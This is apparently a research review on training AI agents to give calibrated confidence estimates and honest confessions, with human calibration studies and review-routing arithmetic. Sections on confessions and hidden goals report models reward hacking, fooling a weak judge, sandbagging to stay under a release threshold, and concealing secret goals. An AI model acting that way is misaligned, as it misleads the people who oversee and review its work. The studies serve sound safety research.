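In WebShop, all six confidence rewards gave similar results, including one based on absolute error, which is an improper scoring rule. This doesn't show that an improper rule produces honest probabilities, because an agent that pushes every estimate towards 0% or 100% can still keep them in much the same order.

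### Results in the live household simulation

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own attempts and tested it on 128 new tasks. A control version received extra reward only for writing a readable confidence figure.

| Measure | Untrained | Readable-format reward only | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| Average confidence, all steps | 47.5% | 47.4% | 8.2–16.3% |
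| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49.3% | 46.5% | 56.1–65.7% |

The rewards didn't reduce task success, and the control shows that the gains came from scoring the confidence, not from teaching the format.

Most of the calibration gain comes from learning the base rate. Between 4.6% and 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, depending on the agent, so an agent that always predicted that share would get a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents' scores cover the same range. In the first three steps, about a fifth of which belong to successful attempts, the trained agents beat a constant forecast by roughly 3% to 12%.

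The extra reward for confidence near 50% seems to account for the remaining error. The two agents trained with this reward stated an average confidence of about 16%, while roughly 5% of their steps were part of successful attempts. This 11-point gap is about the size of their calibration error, and the formula above predicts a gap of this kind.

### Which tasks will fail, and which attempts

The gain in ranking came mostly from distinguishing between tasks. Before training, the agent learned little about a task until it had taken an action and seen the result. When Hathidara set it to produce its most likely output, it stated a confidence of exactly 50 at the first step on all 64 tasks in a trial. Training raised the AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, even though the agent had received no feedback at that point. This happened because the reward lowers confidence at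 every step, including the first, when all six attempts at a task fail.

The agents did not get measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. In the first three steps, the within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterward. On tasks that allowed a direct comparison, all four trained agents scored slightly lower than the untrained one, though none of the changes was statistically significant. No reward passed this test, which was Hathidara's main one. One reward beat the format-only control by 0.13, but that comparison used only five tasks.

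Training gives developers limited benefits. When each agent attempts only the half of the tasks on which its average early confidence is highest, the untrained agent succeeds on 36% of them and the trained agents on 35% to 36%. The untrained agent could already sort tasks by likely success after a few steps, and training mainly let it do so at the first step. An earlier warning saves time on long tasks, but it doesn't help choose between two finished attempts. The most confident estimates were also still too high.

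TextWorld offers only weak evidence of an exception. Training raised success there from 14.6% to 26.2%, and within-task AUROC on shared tasks rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. But averaged over each agent's own tasks, AUROC over the first three steps was about chance, at 0.48 before training, 0.51 after, and 0.52 for the format-only control. The gain in AUROC disappeared by the end of the attempts, and Hathidara could not separate the effect of the confidence reward from that of stating confidence more often.

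Results with a larger, 14-billion-parameter model were in the same direction as in the main experiment, but the interval for its gain included zero. In live WebShop, the agents succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, too few to measure anything. Each live experiment used a single training run. The agents in these experiments choose from a list of actions in a text game, whereas a coding agent can write anything, so it can fail in more ways. It can also test its work before it submits, which gives it more ways to find out whether it succeeded.

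### Agents that search the web or run code

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Confidence Dichotomy* whether tools themselves make a model overconfident. They compared a small Qwen model that answered from memory with versions that could use a search engine or run Python, and looked only at questions that every version got wrong.

Average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% to 95% on one set of trivia questions after the model learned to search. On maths problems from AIME 2024, it fell from 97% to 87% after the model learned to run code, which is still far too high for wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something, which the model wrongly treats as support, while faulty code often produces an error message. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the search questions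 were trivia and the code questions were maths.

They then trained three models to search and to state their confidence in the final answer. With the Brier reward at weight 1, correct and wrong answers get the same reward when the stated confidence is 0%. To separate the two, they designed a reward that gives at least 1 for any correct answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. The table shows results on 1,000 short factual questions of a kind the models had not trained on.

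| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | Calibration error | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Calibration error | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 34.8% | 0.61 | 40.7% | 0.44 | 42.2% | 0.29 |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 1 | 21.2% | 0.03 | 24.4% | 0.05 | 33.1% | 0.04 |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 1/3 | 35.8% | 0.20 | 40.5% | 0.18 | 40.1% | 0.13 |
| Separated reward | 36.6% | 0.19 | 40.9% | 0.15 | 41.8% | 0.11 |

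The best calibration came with a large loss of accuracy, which Xuan and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The proof that a Brier weight of 1 never makes deliberate failure worthwhile doesn't rule this out, because it covers agents that state their true chance of success, and these models started out badly overconfident. Under the weight-1 reward, an agent that is right 43% of the time and always reports 95% confidence gets an average of −0.09, while one that gives up and reports 0% gets 0. Giving up therefore brings more reward until the agent learns to lower its estimates. With a weight of 1/3, the same overconfident agent gets 0.26 by trying. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because Damani and colleagues' model also started out badly overconfident, and they found almost no loss of accuracy with the same reward on single answers.

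The separated reward is also less new than it looks, because when its weights for right and wrong answers are both β, it equals the Brier reward with weight β/(1 + β), multiplied by 1 + β. A Brier weight below 1 keeps the reward for success higher than the reward for failure at every level of confidence, and this appears to be what protected accuracy.

The separated reward also improved calibration when the agents used a live web search, and accuracy barely changed. For maths with code, it reduced the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024. Xuan and colleagues tested models of three to seven billion parameters on questions with short answers, and they note that the results may not extend to larger models or open-ended work.

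### Coding agents that forecast their next step

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses the many intermediate results a coding agent receives as training labels. Before each action, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation and forecasts whether its next check will pass, fail or not apply, and whether the command will finish cleanly. It then marks the forecast "trust" or "abstain". The action runs either way, and a program compares the result with the forecast.

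Two signals train these statements. The first adjusts the model directly to give more probability to the result that occurred, which amounts to the logarithmic rule. The second scores the decision to trust a forecast. Trusting a correct forecast adds α to the score, trusting a wrong one subtracts γ, and abstaining subtracts a small fixed amount κ. Without the abstention penalty, setting γ = αt/(1 − t) would make trusting worthwhile on average only when the forecast's probability of being correct exceeds t. Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic in the penalties they propose for wrong answers. The abstention penalty lowers the threshold slightly, to t − κ/(α + γ), and means the agent can't avoid risk without losing points.

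Finally, the algorithm compares steps that have the same forecast but come from different attempts at the same task. A step earns extra credit when the forecasts from that point on turn out better than those after comparable steps. Ordinary training gives every step in an attempt the same credit, even if one bad edit caused the failure.

Percentages of tasks solved after training were as follows.

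| Benchmark and model | Same training without forecasts | Forecasts only | Forecasts and step-by-step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 7B | 24.4% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 14B | 41.8% | 43.6% | 46.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 32B | 51.0% | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 9B | 18.0% | 22.5% | 24.7% |

About half of the 32B model's improvement came from making and learning from forecasts, and the rest came from the finer credit. The share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69% during training, and the number the agent marked as trusted doubled. Ge and colleagues also used the forecasts at run time. When the agent abstained or predicted a failure, it drafted three alternative actions and ran the one with the best forecast. This raised the 14B model's score by another 2.4 points and the 32B model's by 0.6.

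These gains show that predicting results can help an agent do better work, not just describe it. However, the agent chooses which checks to run and can improve its accuracy by running ones with obvious results, so part of the rise from 44% to 69% may reflect easier predictions. On repository tasks, the agent forecasts the results of tests and scripts it runs itself, and it could get all of these right without knowing whether the hidden tests will pass. On command-line tasks, the check runs only once per attempt, so forecasting its result may come close to predicting the final verdict, but the agent still gives a category and a trust label instead of a probability.

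### Confessions

A program can score a forecast only if it is given the result. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train honest reports without knowing the result. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, a system message prompts it to write a report. The model lists every stated or implied instruction the answer should have followed, whether the answer followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate model grades the report for completeness and accuracy, and the grade never affects the reward for the main answer.

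The judge has no list of correct verdicts, so in principle the model could fool it with a false report. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty still usually earns more reward, because it is easier to admit a fault convincingly than to hide it. If the judge accepts false denials half the time, for example, the model earns more by admitting a fault as long as the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time. If the model has rigged its code to pass the tests, it can point to the line responsible, and checking one line is easier than searching a whole program for faults.

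The argument depends on the model having something definite to point to, so it is weaker when the model only suspects an error and can't prove it. It also gives little protection against faults that the judge almost never notices, because denying them succeeds nearly every time and admitting them earns more reward only if the judge accepts the admission even more reliably.

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a weak judge for both its answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, such as a letter alternating 12-word and 18-word sentences. The model learned to fool the judge with answers that looked better but were worse. Over the same training, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. This is good evidence that the two rewards can push a model's behavior in different directions, but failures in this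 task are easy to check by counting words.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating, ignoring instructions or making things up, the model broke the rules and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That rate depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it fails to admit it. The model would have failed to admit about 9% of its violations if it misbehaved in half the cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

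The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compares confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, since it already reported this correctly most of the time. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to list the behaviour as a failure to follow an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. The change may reflect greater honesty, a more careful search for faults, or firmer wording. These possibilities are hard to separate because the untrained model already confessed fairly well.

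Results got worse after training on one test, where the model learns that it won't be released if it scores above 50% and so has a reason to answer badly on purpose. The trained model often admitted that its answers were wrong but didn't say that it was trying to stay under the limit.

Most of the other missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Confessions also cover only what the model is asked to report. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring program the confession instead of the model's private reasoning, the monitor did worse in many cases and better in some. But confessions still work when the model answers without writing any reasoning, where a monitor would have nothing else to read.

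### Training a model to admit hidden goals

A model trained to admit mistakes on easy questions can also admit them in quite different situations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each shown once with a right answer and once with a wrong one already in the conversation. The model learned to reply truthfully when the user then asked whether the answer had been correct. The training used only 770 examples and no reinforcement learning. It also taught the model to give the wrong answers, deliberately lowering its accuracy on these questions.

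They then gave the model longer tasks, some lasting 150 turns, with a second goal that it had to hide. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors and was told to choose only American Airlines, even when other airlines were much cheaper. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden goal. The original model always denied it. The trained model reliably admitted it, and the questioning scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means finding every hidden goal with no false alarms. The trained model falsely admitted to a hidden goal in at most 1% of the tasks without one.

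Getting the details was harder. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task. Asking whether its behaviour was harmful worked less well than asking directly about its goals. The training improved the model's reports but didn't stop it from pursuing the secret goal.

The secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it could read. An agent that doesn't know its code is broken has no such text to repeat. Li and colleagues also found that the model admitted the goal whether or not it had achieved it, so the admission doesn't indicate whether the model succeeded.

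Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, add a small set of trained weights that makes a model describe hidden behaviours it learned in training, such as giving false answers under a narrow condition. The method detected all seven behaviours they had planted, and gave invented descriptions about half as often as an earlier method. Its reports describe a model's general habits, so they might help explain why an agent overclaims, but they would not show whether a particular piece of work is finished.

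### What a probability and a confession can reveal

A probability and a confession detect different errors, and the difference depends mainly on what the agent knows.

| What happened | A well-trained estimate of passing | An honest confession |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake it didn't notice | Low, if it has learned that it often fails such tasks | Nothing to admit |
| The agent saw a relevant test fail and submitted anyway | Low | Names the test |
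| The agent wrote the expected answers into the code | High, and correct | Describes the shortcut |
| The agent knowingly skipped a requirement that no test covers | Unaffected | Names the requirement |
| The tests reject correct work | Low, if it has learned how such tests behave | Nothing to admit |

An agent can report a low probability of success without knowing that it did anything wrong. Hathidara's agents lowered their confidence on tasks they were likely to fail before receiving any feedback, because similar attempts had failed in training. An agent can confess a fault only if it recognises it, which is why the cases OpenAI's confessions missed were mostly due to confusion.

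In coding, most of the failures that Cuadron and Gupta examined came after the tests the agent chose to run had passed, so the agent probably had nothing to confess. In a much smaller share, a test that later failed was already named in the agent's output, so the agent could have mentioned it in a confession. An agent trained to give accurate probabilities might warn about both kinds of failure, but a single probability would not show where the problem was.

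Developers can train an agent to predict its probability of success only on tasks whose results can be tested, because each prediction has to be scored against a result. They can train confessions on any kind of task, because a judge scores them, but they have to trust that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the judge.

### Training with hidden tests

No published training run appears to reward a coding agent for how accurately it estimates the chance that its finished submission will pass hidden tests, though several include parts of this design.

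Standard training with hidden tests, as Zhang and colleagues describe it for SWE-Gym, rewards only the patch and doesn't ask the agent to estimate its success. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a reward that gives partial credit for each requirement whose hidden checks pass, but falls to zero if the agent breaks any existing behaviour. A developer who added estimates to that system could score one for each requirement, but would also need an estimate of the risk of breaking something else. Otherwise, an agent that met nine of ten requirements and broke an old feature would report 90% success on work that received no reward.

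*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses a separate judge to predict the final test result of a coding attempt before the tests run. The judge reads the unfinished attempt and scores it on criteria such as whether the agent found the relevant code and whether it checked for new faults after editing. This could stop hopeless attempts early, but it doesn't teach the agent to report on its own work.

The missing experiment may not need as much agent time as the training on single answers suggests. Training pipelines already run the hidden tests, so an estimate would add only a line of text to each submission. Hathidara's live training used 2,880 attempts (120 rounds of 24) on a pool of 45 tasks. The same number of coding attempts, at half an hour each, would take 1,440 hours of agent time, compared with 320,000 for a run the size of Damani and colleagues'. In the household simulation, this many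 attempts were enough to teach an agent its base rate and let it recognise many hard tasks at the first step, but not enough to show any gain in telling its good attempts from its bad ones.

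## Studies of how people judge their own work

Psychologists taught people to state accurate probabilities decades before anyone tried it with language models. Their experiments help separate the difficulties any forecaster faces from those caused by how developers train models.

### Calibration training in the laboratory

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions. For each question, subjects chose between two answers and stated the probability that their choice was right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. According to Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, subjects saw a graph after each session of how often they had been right at each level of confidence, with scores for calibration and overconfidence. They discussed it with an experimenter for five to ten minutes but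 were not told which answers were correct.

Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions gave the same result. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of these subjects three to twelve months later on 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates. They compared the subjects with 12 untrained people and with eight experts, themselves included, who had studied the research on overconfidence.

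| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Average squared calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The trained group was the best calibrated. All eight experts were underconfident. They knew that people tend to be overconfident and had apparently overcorrected.

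### The hard-easy effect

People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. To study this hard-easy effect, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used questions that compared two numbers, such as the populations of two cities, and sorted them by the ratio between the numbers, since close numbers are harder to compare. They had to sort the questions without using people's answers. If a researcher calls a question hard because most people got it wrong, those people will look overconfident on it almost by definition. A study of agents would have the same problem if it called a task hard because the agents had failed it.

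Subjects got 58% of the hard questions right and 81% of the easy ones. Ideally, their average confidence would also have been about 23 points higher on the easy questions. Among untrained subjects, confidence rose on average only 37% as much as accuracy did. The figure was 30% for the trained group, not a significant difference, and 60% for the experts.

The trained subjects got 67% of the questions right both in the last round of their training and on the retest. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledge that the group may have done well only because the two tests were equally difficult. Subjects could have learned how confident to be on questions of that difficulty without getting better at noticing when a question was harder, which weakens the case for the training.

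### Knowing the subject and knowing one's limits

Stone and Opel tested whether one kind of training can improve both calibration and discrimination. Participants judged which of two periods a work of art came from. One group received feedback on its calibration, another learned how to tell the periods apart, and a third received neither. These are the results on the hard slides:

| | Calibration feedback | Lessons in the subject | Neither |
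|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before | 56% | 57% | 58% |
| Correct answers after | 58% | 71% | 60% |
| Overconfidence before | 19 points | 18 points | 19 points |
| Overconfidence after | 11 points | 18 points | 17 points |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence, mainly because people stopped claiming certainty, but it did not improve their discrimination. The lessons improved discrimination but left overconfidence unchanged. On easy slides, though, the lessons raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11 because confidence grew faster than accuracy. Similarly, models trained only for correctness give better answers but remain overconfident.

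Professionals may do no better. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The analysts compared the populations of cities and gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Before the course, they were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the comparisons. The course lowered their confidence on both tasks, which improved their calibration on the ranges but worsened it on the comparisons. Averaged over the two tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but the final average was close to zero because the remaining errors cancelled out.

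The analysts who improved most on one task were not the ones who improved most on the other, although both tasks were about city populations. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly taught people to be less confident. Their study had no untrained control group, but practice alone would not easily explain why the comparisons got worse.

### Weather forecasters and forecasting tournaments

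Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain to the public nationwide since 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities for rain and daily temperatures.

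Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every working day and soon learn the result. Kelly and Mandel point out that racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who also get quick feedback, are well calibrated too. These comparisons can't prove that feedback causes good calibration. Weather forecasters can also consult statistical forecasts, and rain in one place may be easier to predict than the subjects of most laboratory questions.

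There is also a theoretical reason to expect feedback to matter. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, asked when a rational person should expect to be well calibrated. Suppose someone forecasts 100 similar events and believes that they all have the same chance of happening, either 20% or 80%, with both equally likely. Without seeing any results, the honest forecast is 50% every time. But the forecaster expects about 20 or about 80 of the events to happen, and so expects to be poorly calibrated. A forecaster who learns each result will soon see which rate is right and can adjust. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be well calibrated may be misplaced.

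In a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, volunteers gave probabilities for political events around the world. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave some of the volunteers less than an hour of training in methods such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Their paper *Developing expert political judgment* reports that the training lowered Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. For example, a score of 0.20 would fall to between about 0.18 and 0.19.

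The effect is small but credible, because this study, unlike many earlier ones, did not rely on poorly motivated students and a single session. Practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training. The total score doesn't show whether the volunteers' calibration or their discrimination improved.

### People judging their own finished work

A student who reports that a programming exercise is finished is in much the same position as a coding agent, unlike weather forecasters and tournament volunteers, who predict events they can't control. In *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course*, Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026) checked 11,093 such reports by 203 students. The course had 60 tasks of rising difficulty, from printing a line of text to implementing a form of encryption. For each task a student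 reported as mastered, a teaching assistant ran the code and asked a question about it.

The students demonstrated 98.1% of the tasks they had reported. All 208 false reports came from 44 students and concerned the last nine tasks, where an average of 17.6% of reports were false. A student who had done the first 51 tasks could therefore have reported them all without thinking and still had an apparently perfect record on them.

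Several features of the course make 98.1% look better than an agent's figure would. Assistants checked only the tasks that students reported, so the study could detect overconfidence but not underconfidence. Students could also leave a task unreported, whereas an agent usually has to submit something. They could repeat a failed check as often as they liked, and the records include only the final result. If a student claimed ten tasks too early, failed every check and passed them all a week later, the study would count ten accurate claims.

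The students also knew what the check involved and had already produced screenshots of their program's output. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which students judged their work very accurately once they had explicit criteria. The points for each task, which were shown on a public leaderboard, may also have led students to gamble on false claims, but they don't seem to have been the main cause. One easy task was worth the maximum of 25 points, and none of the 195 students who reported it made a false claim.

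Experience doesn't guarantee accurate self-assessment either. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected the tools to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools. Those tools are now out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of how much current ones help. The misjudgement is still informative because the developers did each task only once. They never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition, so ordinary work gave them no feedback on whether the tools saved time.

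### Paying people for accurate probabilities

Under a proper scoring rule, people who want the highest average payment do best by reporting the probability they believe. Many people also dislike risk, which gives them a reason to report a probability closer to 50%, since this reduces the difference between the two possible payments. Suppose a subject earns the Brier reward, in dollars, for predicting an event, and values money according to its square root. If she believes the event has a 70% chance of happening, her best answer is about 65%. If she believes 90%, it is about 83%.

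Economists have tried to remove this problem by paying in lottery tickets, so that a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson, 2022) found that subjects still misreported, and that giving them information about the payments made this worse. Their errors tended towards 50%. When subjects chose directly among the possible payment schemes, most did not pick the best one for them. A proper scoring rule can therefore fail because people misunderstand it, and explaining the rule in full may distort their reports more than telling them that honest reporting gives them the best chance of winning.

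Giving people scores as feedback doesn't always improve their calibration. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) found no improvement under either of the two training regimes they tried.

Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich showed in a 2013 study that people's stated probabilities also changed when they had a financial stake in the event or could hedge their prediction with another bet. Someone who stands to gain if an event happens can understate its chance so that the prediction pays more if it doesn't. Reputation can have a similar effect. Kelly and Mandel cite research in which intelligence analysts' forecasts were most underconfident when the analysts were likely to be held accountable for mistakes.

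People who can influence the result may also make their predictions come true. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked their experts to be as well calibrated as possible. Five of the experts stated 50% confidence on 19% of the easy questions and got 65% of those right, so they knew more than they thought. The other three had strategies for questions where they would state 50%. One always picked the first answer, and another left the choice blank so that the computer chose. These strategies make the 50% accurate by discarding whatever the expert knew about the question. This is a mild human version of confidence reward hacking, and it happened with no money involved.

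### How far the comparison with models goes

In both people and models, feedback changes overall confidence more easily than it improves discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. Stone and Opel's participants learned to avoid extreme estimates, but their discrimination did not improve. Hathidara's household agents became better calibrated mostly by learning the base rate. Most of Barkan and colleagues' models responded to their own failures by taking fewer jobs rather than choosing better ones.

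Transfer is narrow for both people and models, and the hard-easy effect is one way to compare them. Between two unfamiliar sets of questions, the average confidence of Damani and colleagues' question-answering model changed only about 19% as much as its accuracy, compared with 37% for untrained people. The comparison is rough because the model faced a much wider range of difficulty, but both adjusted their confidence far too little.

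Models can get much more practice than people. Each subject in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's longer experiment made 2,200 judgements, while Damani and colleagues' model had nearly 300 times as many scored attempts. Agents have much less of this advantage, since Hathidara's learned from 2,880 attempts. But people seem to get more out of each result. The subjects had made nearly all their improvement after 200 answers, because someone summarized their errors and they could apply the lesson at once. A reward gives a model no such summary, so it has to identify its habitual errors from many separate scores.

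The largest difference between training people and training AI systems is what the training changes. A person who sees a graph of their overconfidence can report lower numbers and keep answering as before. Stone and Opel's feedback group answered almost the same share of hard questions correctly before and after training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the same network that does the work, so a reward for accurate estimates can also change the work itself. However, every copy of the trained model gets the benefit, while each person has to be trained separately.

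Weather forecasters also keep receiving results throughout their careers, whereas a model's training usually ends before people use it. If users give the model harder work than it was trained on, nothing corrects its estimates unless the developer collects new outcomes and uses them to retrain the model or recalibrate its estimates. By Kadane and Lichtenstein's argument, even a perfectly rational agent that was unsure of its success rate on the new work would have no reason to expect its estimates to be well calibrated without those outcomes.

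## Using an agent's stated confidence to decide what people review

A team that receives more work from agents than it can read has to accept some of it unchecked. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that agents sent to popular open-source projects. About 13,000 have a recorded review, and for 59% of those the only reviewers were other agents. Maintainers may have read more pull requests without commenting. Agents' estimates of their own success, if accurate, could help a team choose what people should read.

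### The review threshold

Suppose a review costs R, an error that gets through costs L, and a review catches a share d of errors. For a submission with a chance q of being right, the expected costs are:

- accepting it unread: (1 − q)L
- reviewing it: R + (1 − q)(1 − d)L

Review is cheaper when (1 − q)dL is greater than R, which means when q is below 1 − R/(dL).

With R = 1, L = 20 and d = 0.8, the threshold is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. At an estimate of 90%, the expected loss is 2 for accepting the work and 1.4 for reviewing it. At 97%, it is 0.6 for accepting and 1.12 for reviewing. R may be larger for agents' work than teams expect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

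In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) consider the case where review catches every error. They prove that 1 − R/L is then the only threshold that minimises the expected cost if the estimates are calibrated, and that a constant bias in the estimates raises the cost by more the larger it is. Overestimates can do much more damage than underestimates. In the example, reviewing correct work wastes 1, while accepting work that has a 60% chance of being right has an expected cost of 8, compared with 2.6 for reviewing it.

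If an agent is trained to predict whether its work will pass hidden tests, a team has to convert its estimates into probabilities that the work is correct before applying the rule. With the rough error rates for SWE-bench Verified, the agent would estimate only 87% even for work that was certain to be correct, so a threshold of 94% would send everything to review.

A team could also let the model decide when to ask a person, but models differ widely in when they ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan, and told them how often a simple predictor was right in similar cases. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when that accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking, which meant it should ask when the accuracy was below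 75%. It chose correctly 76% of the time, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer.

Fine-tuning on worked calculations raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to nearly 100%, but the score fell to about 84% when the researchers left out the note on accuracy. The model had learned the arithmetic without learning to estimate its own accuracy. A team can do the arithmetic itself, so it needs the agent to provide the estimate.

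### A fixed number of reviews

Teams often don't have time to review everything below the threshold. They then do best to start with the submissions where a review prevents the largest expected loss, dL(1 − q). If d, L and R are the same for every submission, those are the ones with the lowest q. Halving every stated chance of failure would leave the order unchanged, so only discrimination matters under a fixed budget, not calibration.

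Calibration matters when some errors cause larger losses than others. Suppose a change to a payment system has a 95% chance of being right and an error in it would cause a loss of 200, while a change to an internal page has a 50% chance of being right and an error would cause a loss of 4. The expected losses are 10 and 2, so the payment change should be reviewed first. If the agent states 99.5% confidence in the payment change, the expected loss from that change appears to be 1, and the reviewer starts with the internal page instead.

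Using an agent's stated confidence to choose what people review helps little when that confidence only weakly separates good work from bad. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, 65 of GPT-5.2-Codex's 100 patches failed, so someone who reviewed 20 at random would find 13 failures on average. The agent's confidence estimates had an AUROC of 0.58. If the estimates for good and bad patches followed bell curves of equal width, someone who reviewed the 20 patches with the lowest estimates would find about 15 failures. With perfect estimates, they would find 20.

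*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case where the ranking worked well despite imperfect calibration. Jev is a component that decides whether an agent acts alone or escalates a decision. Its calibration error was 0.13, but at a threshold of 0.5 it let the agent make 251 decisions alone, of which 250 were valid. Averaged over all coverage levels, the error rate was 1.9%, compared with 14.5% for escalating at random.

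### When the estimates cluster near 100%

Suppose an agent succeeds on 22 of 100 tasks, as Gemini 3 Pro did in a study by Kaddour and colleagues. It states 99% confidence in 95 submissions and 60% in the other five, and the two groups succeed about equally often. With a threshold of 94%, the team accepts the 95 without review, and about 74 of them are wrong. At the costs above, the total cost is about 1,500, compared with about 410 for reviewing everything.

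Recalibration prevents this loss. Once the team knows that submissions rated 99% succeed 22% of the time, it reviews them all. But the estimates then save no work, and if the team can review only 20 submissions, it has almost no basis for choosing which ones. Those 20 would include about 16 of the 78 failures, and with d = 0.8, the team would catch about 12 of those 16.

The example is close to Gemini's real results, in which patches rated near 100% passed only about 20% of the time. Across the three models, the bug-finding prompt cut the share of failing patches rated 70% or higher from 72% to 45%, so a team that accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would still have accepted nearly half of the failing ones.

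### Studies of routing

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases it is confident about and declines the rest. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. A system's report went to review if its stated confidence was below a threshold. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases, aiming for 76% correct results overall, and checked it on the other half. They assumed reviewers would be right on 90% of the cases they received.

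| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy on most confident half | Share sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 83.7% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 79.2% | 39.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 82.8% | 10.9%, but missed the target |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 74.5% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Based on the published totals, about 16% of Sonnet 5's accepted answers were wrong, compared with about 22% of GPT-5.4's. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so no threshold short of full review met the target.

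These gains are real but small compared with the costs in the earlier example. No system's accepted work reached 90% correct at any threshold. Because the break-even point was 94%, reviewing everything would have cost less than any of these policies.

The agent's estimate also leaves out how likely a reviewer is to catch an error. Suppose one submission has a 60% chance of being right, but a reviewer would catch an error in it only 20% of the time. Another has an 80% chance of being right, and a reviewer would catch an error in it 95% of the time. Review would prevent an error 8% of the time for the first and 19% for the second, so the second should be reviewed first even though it is more likely to be right.

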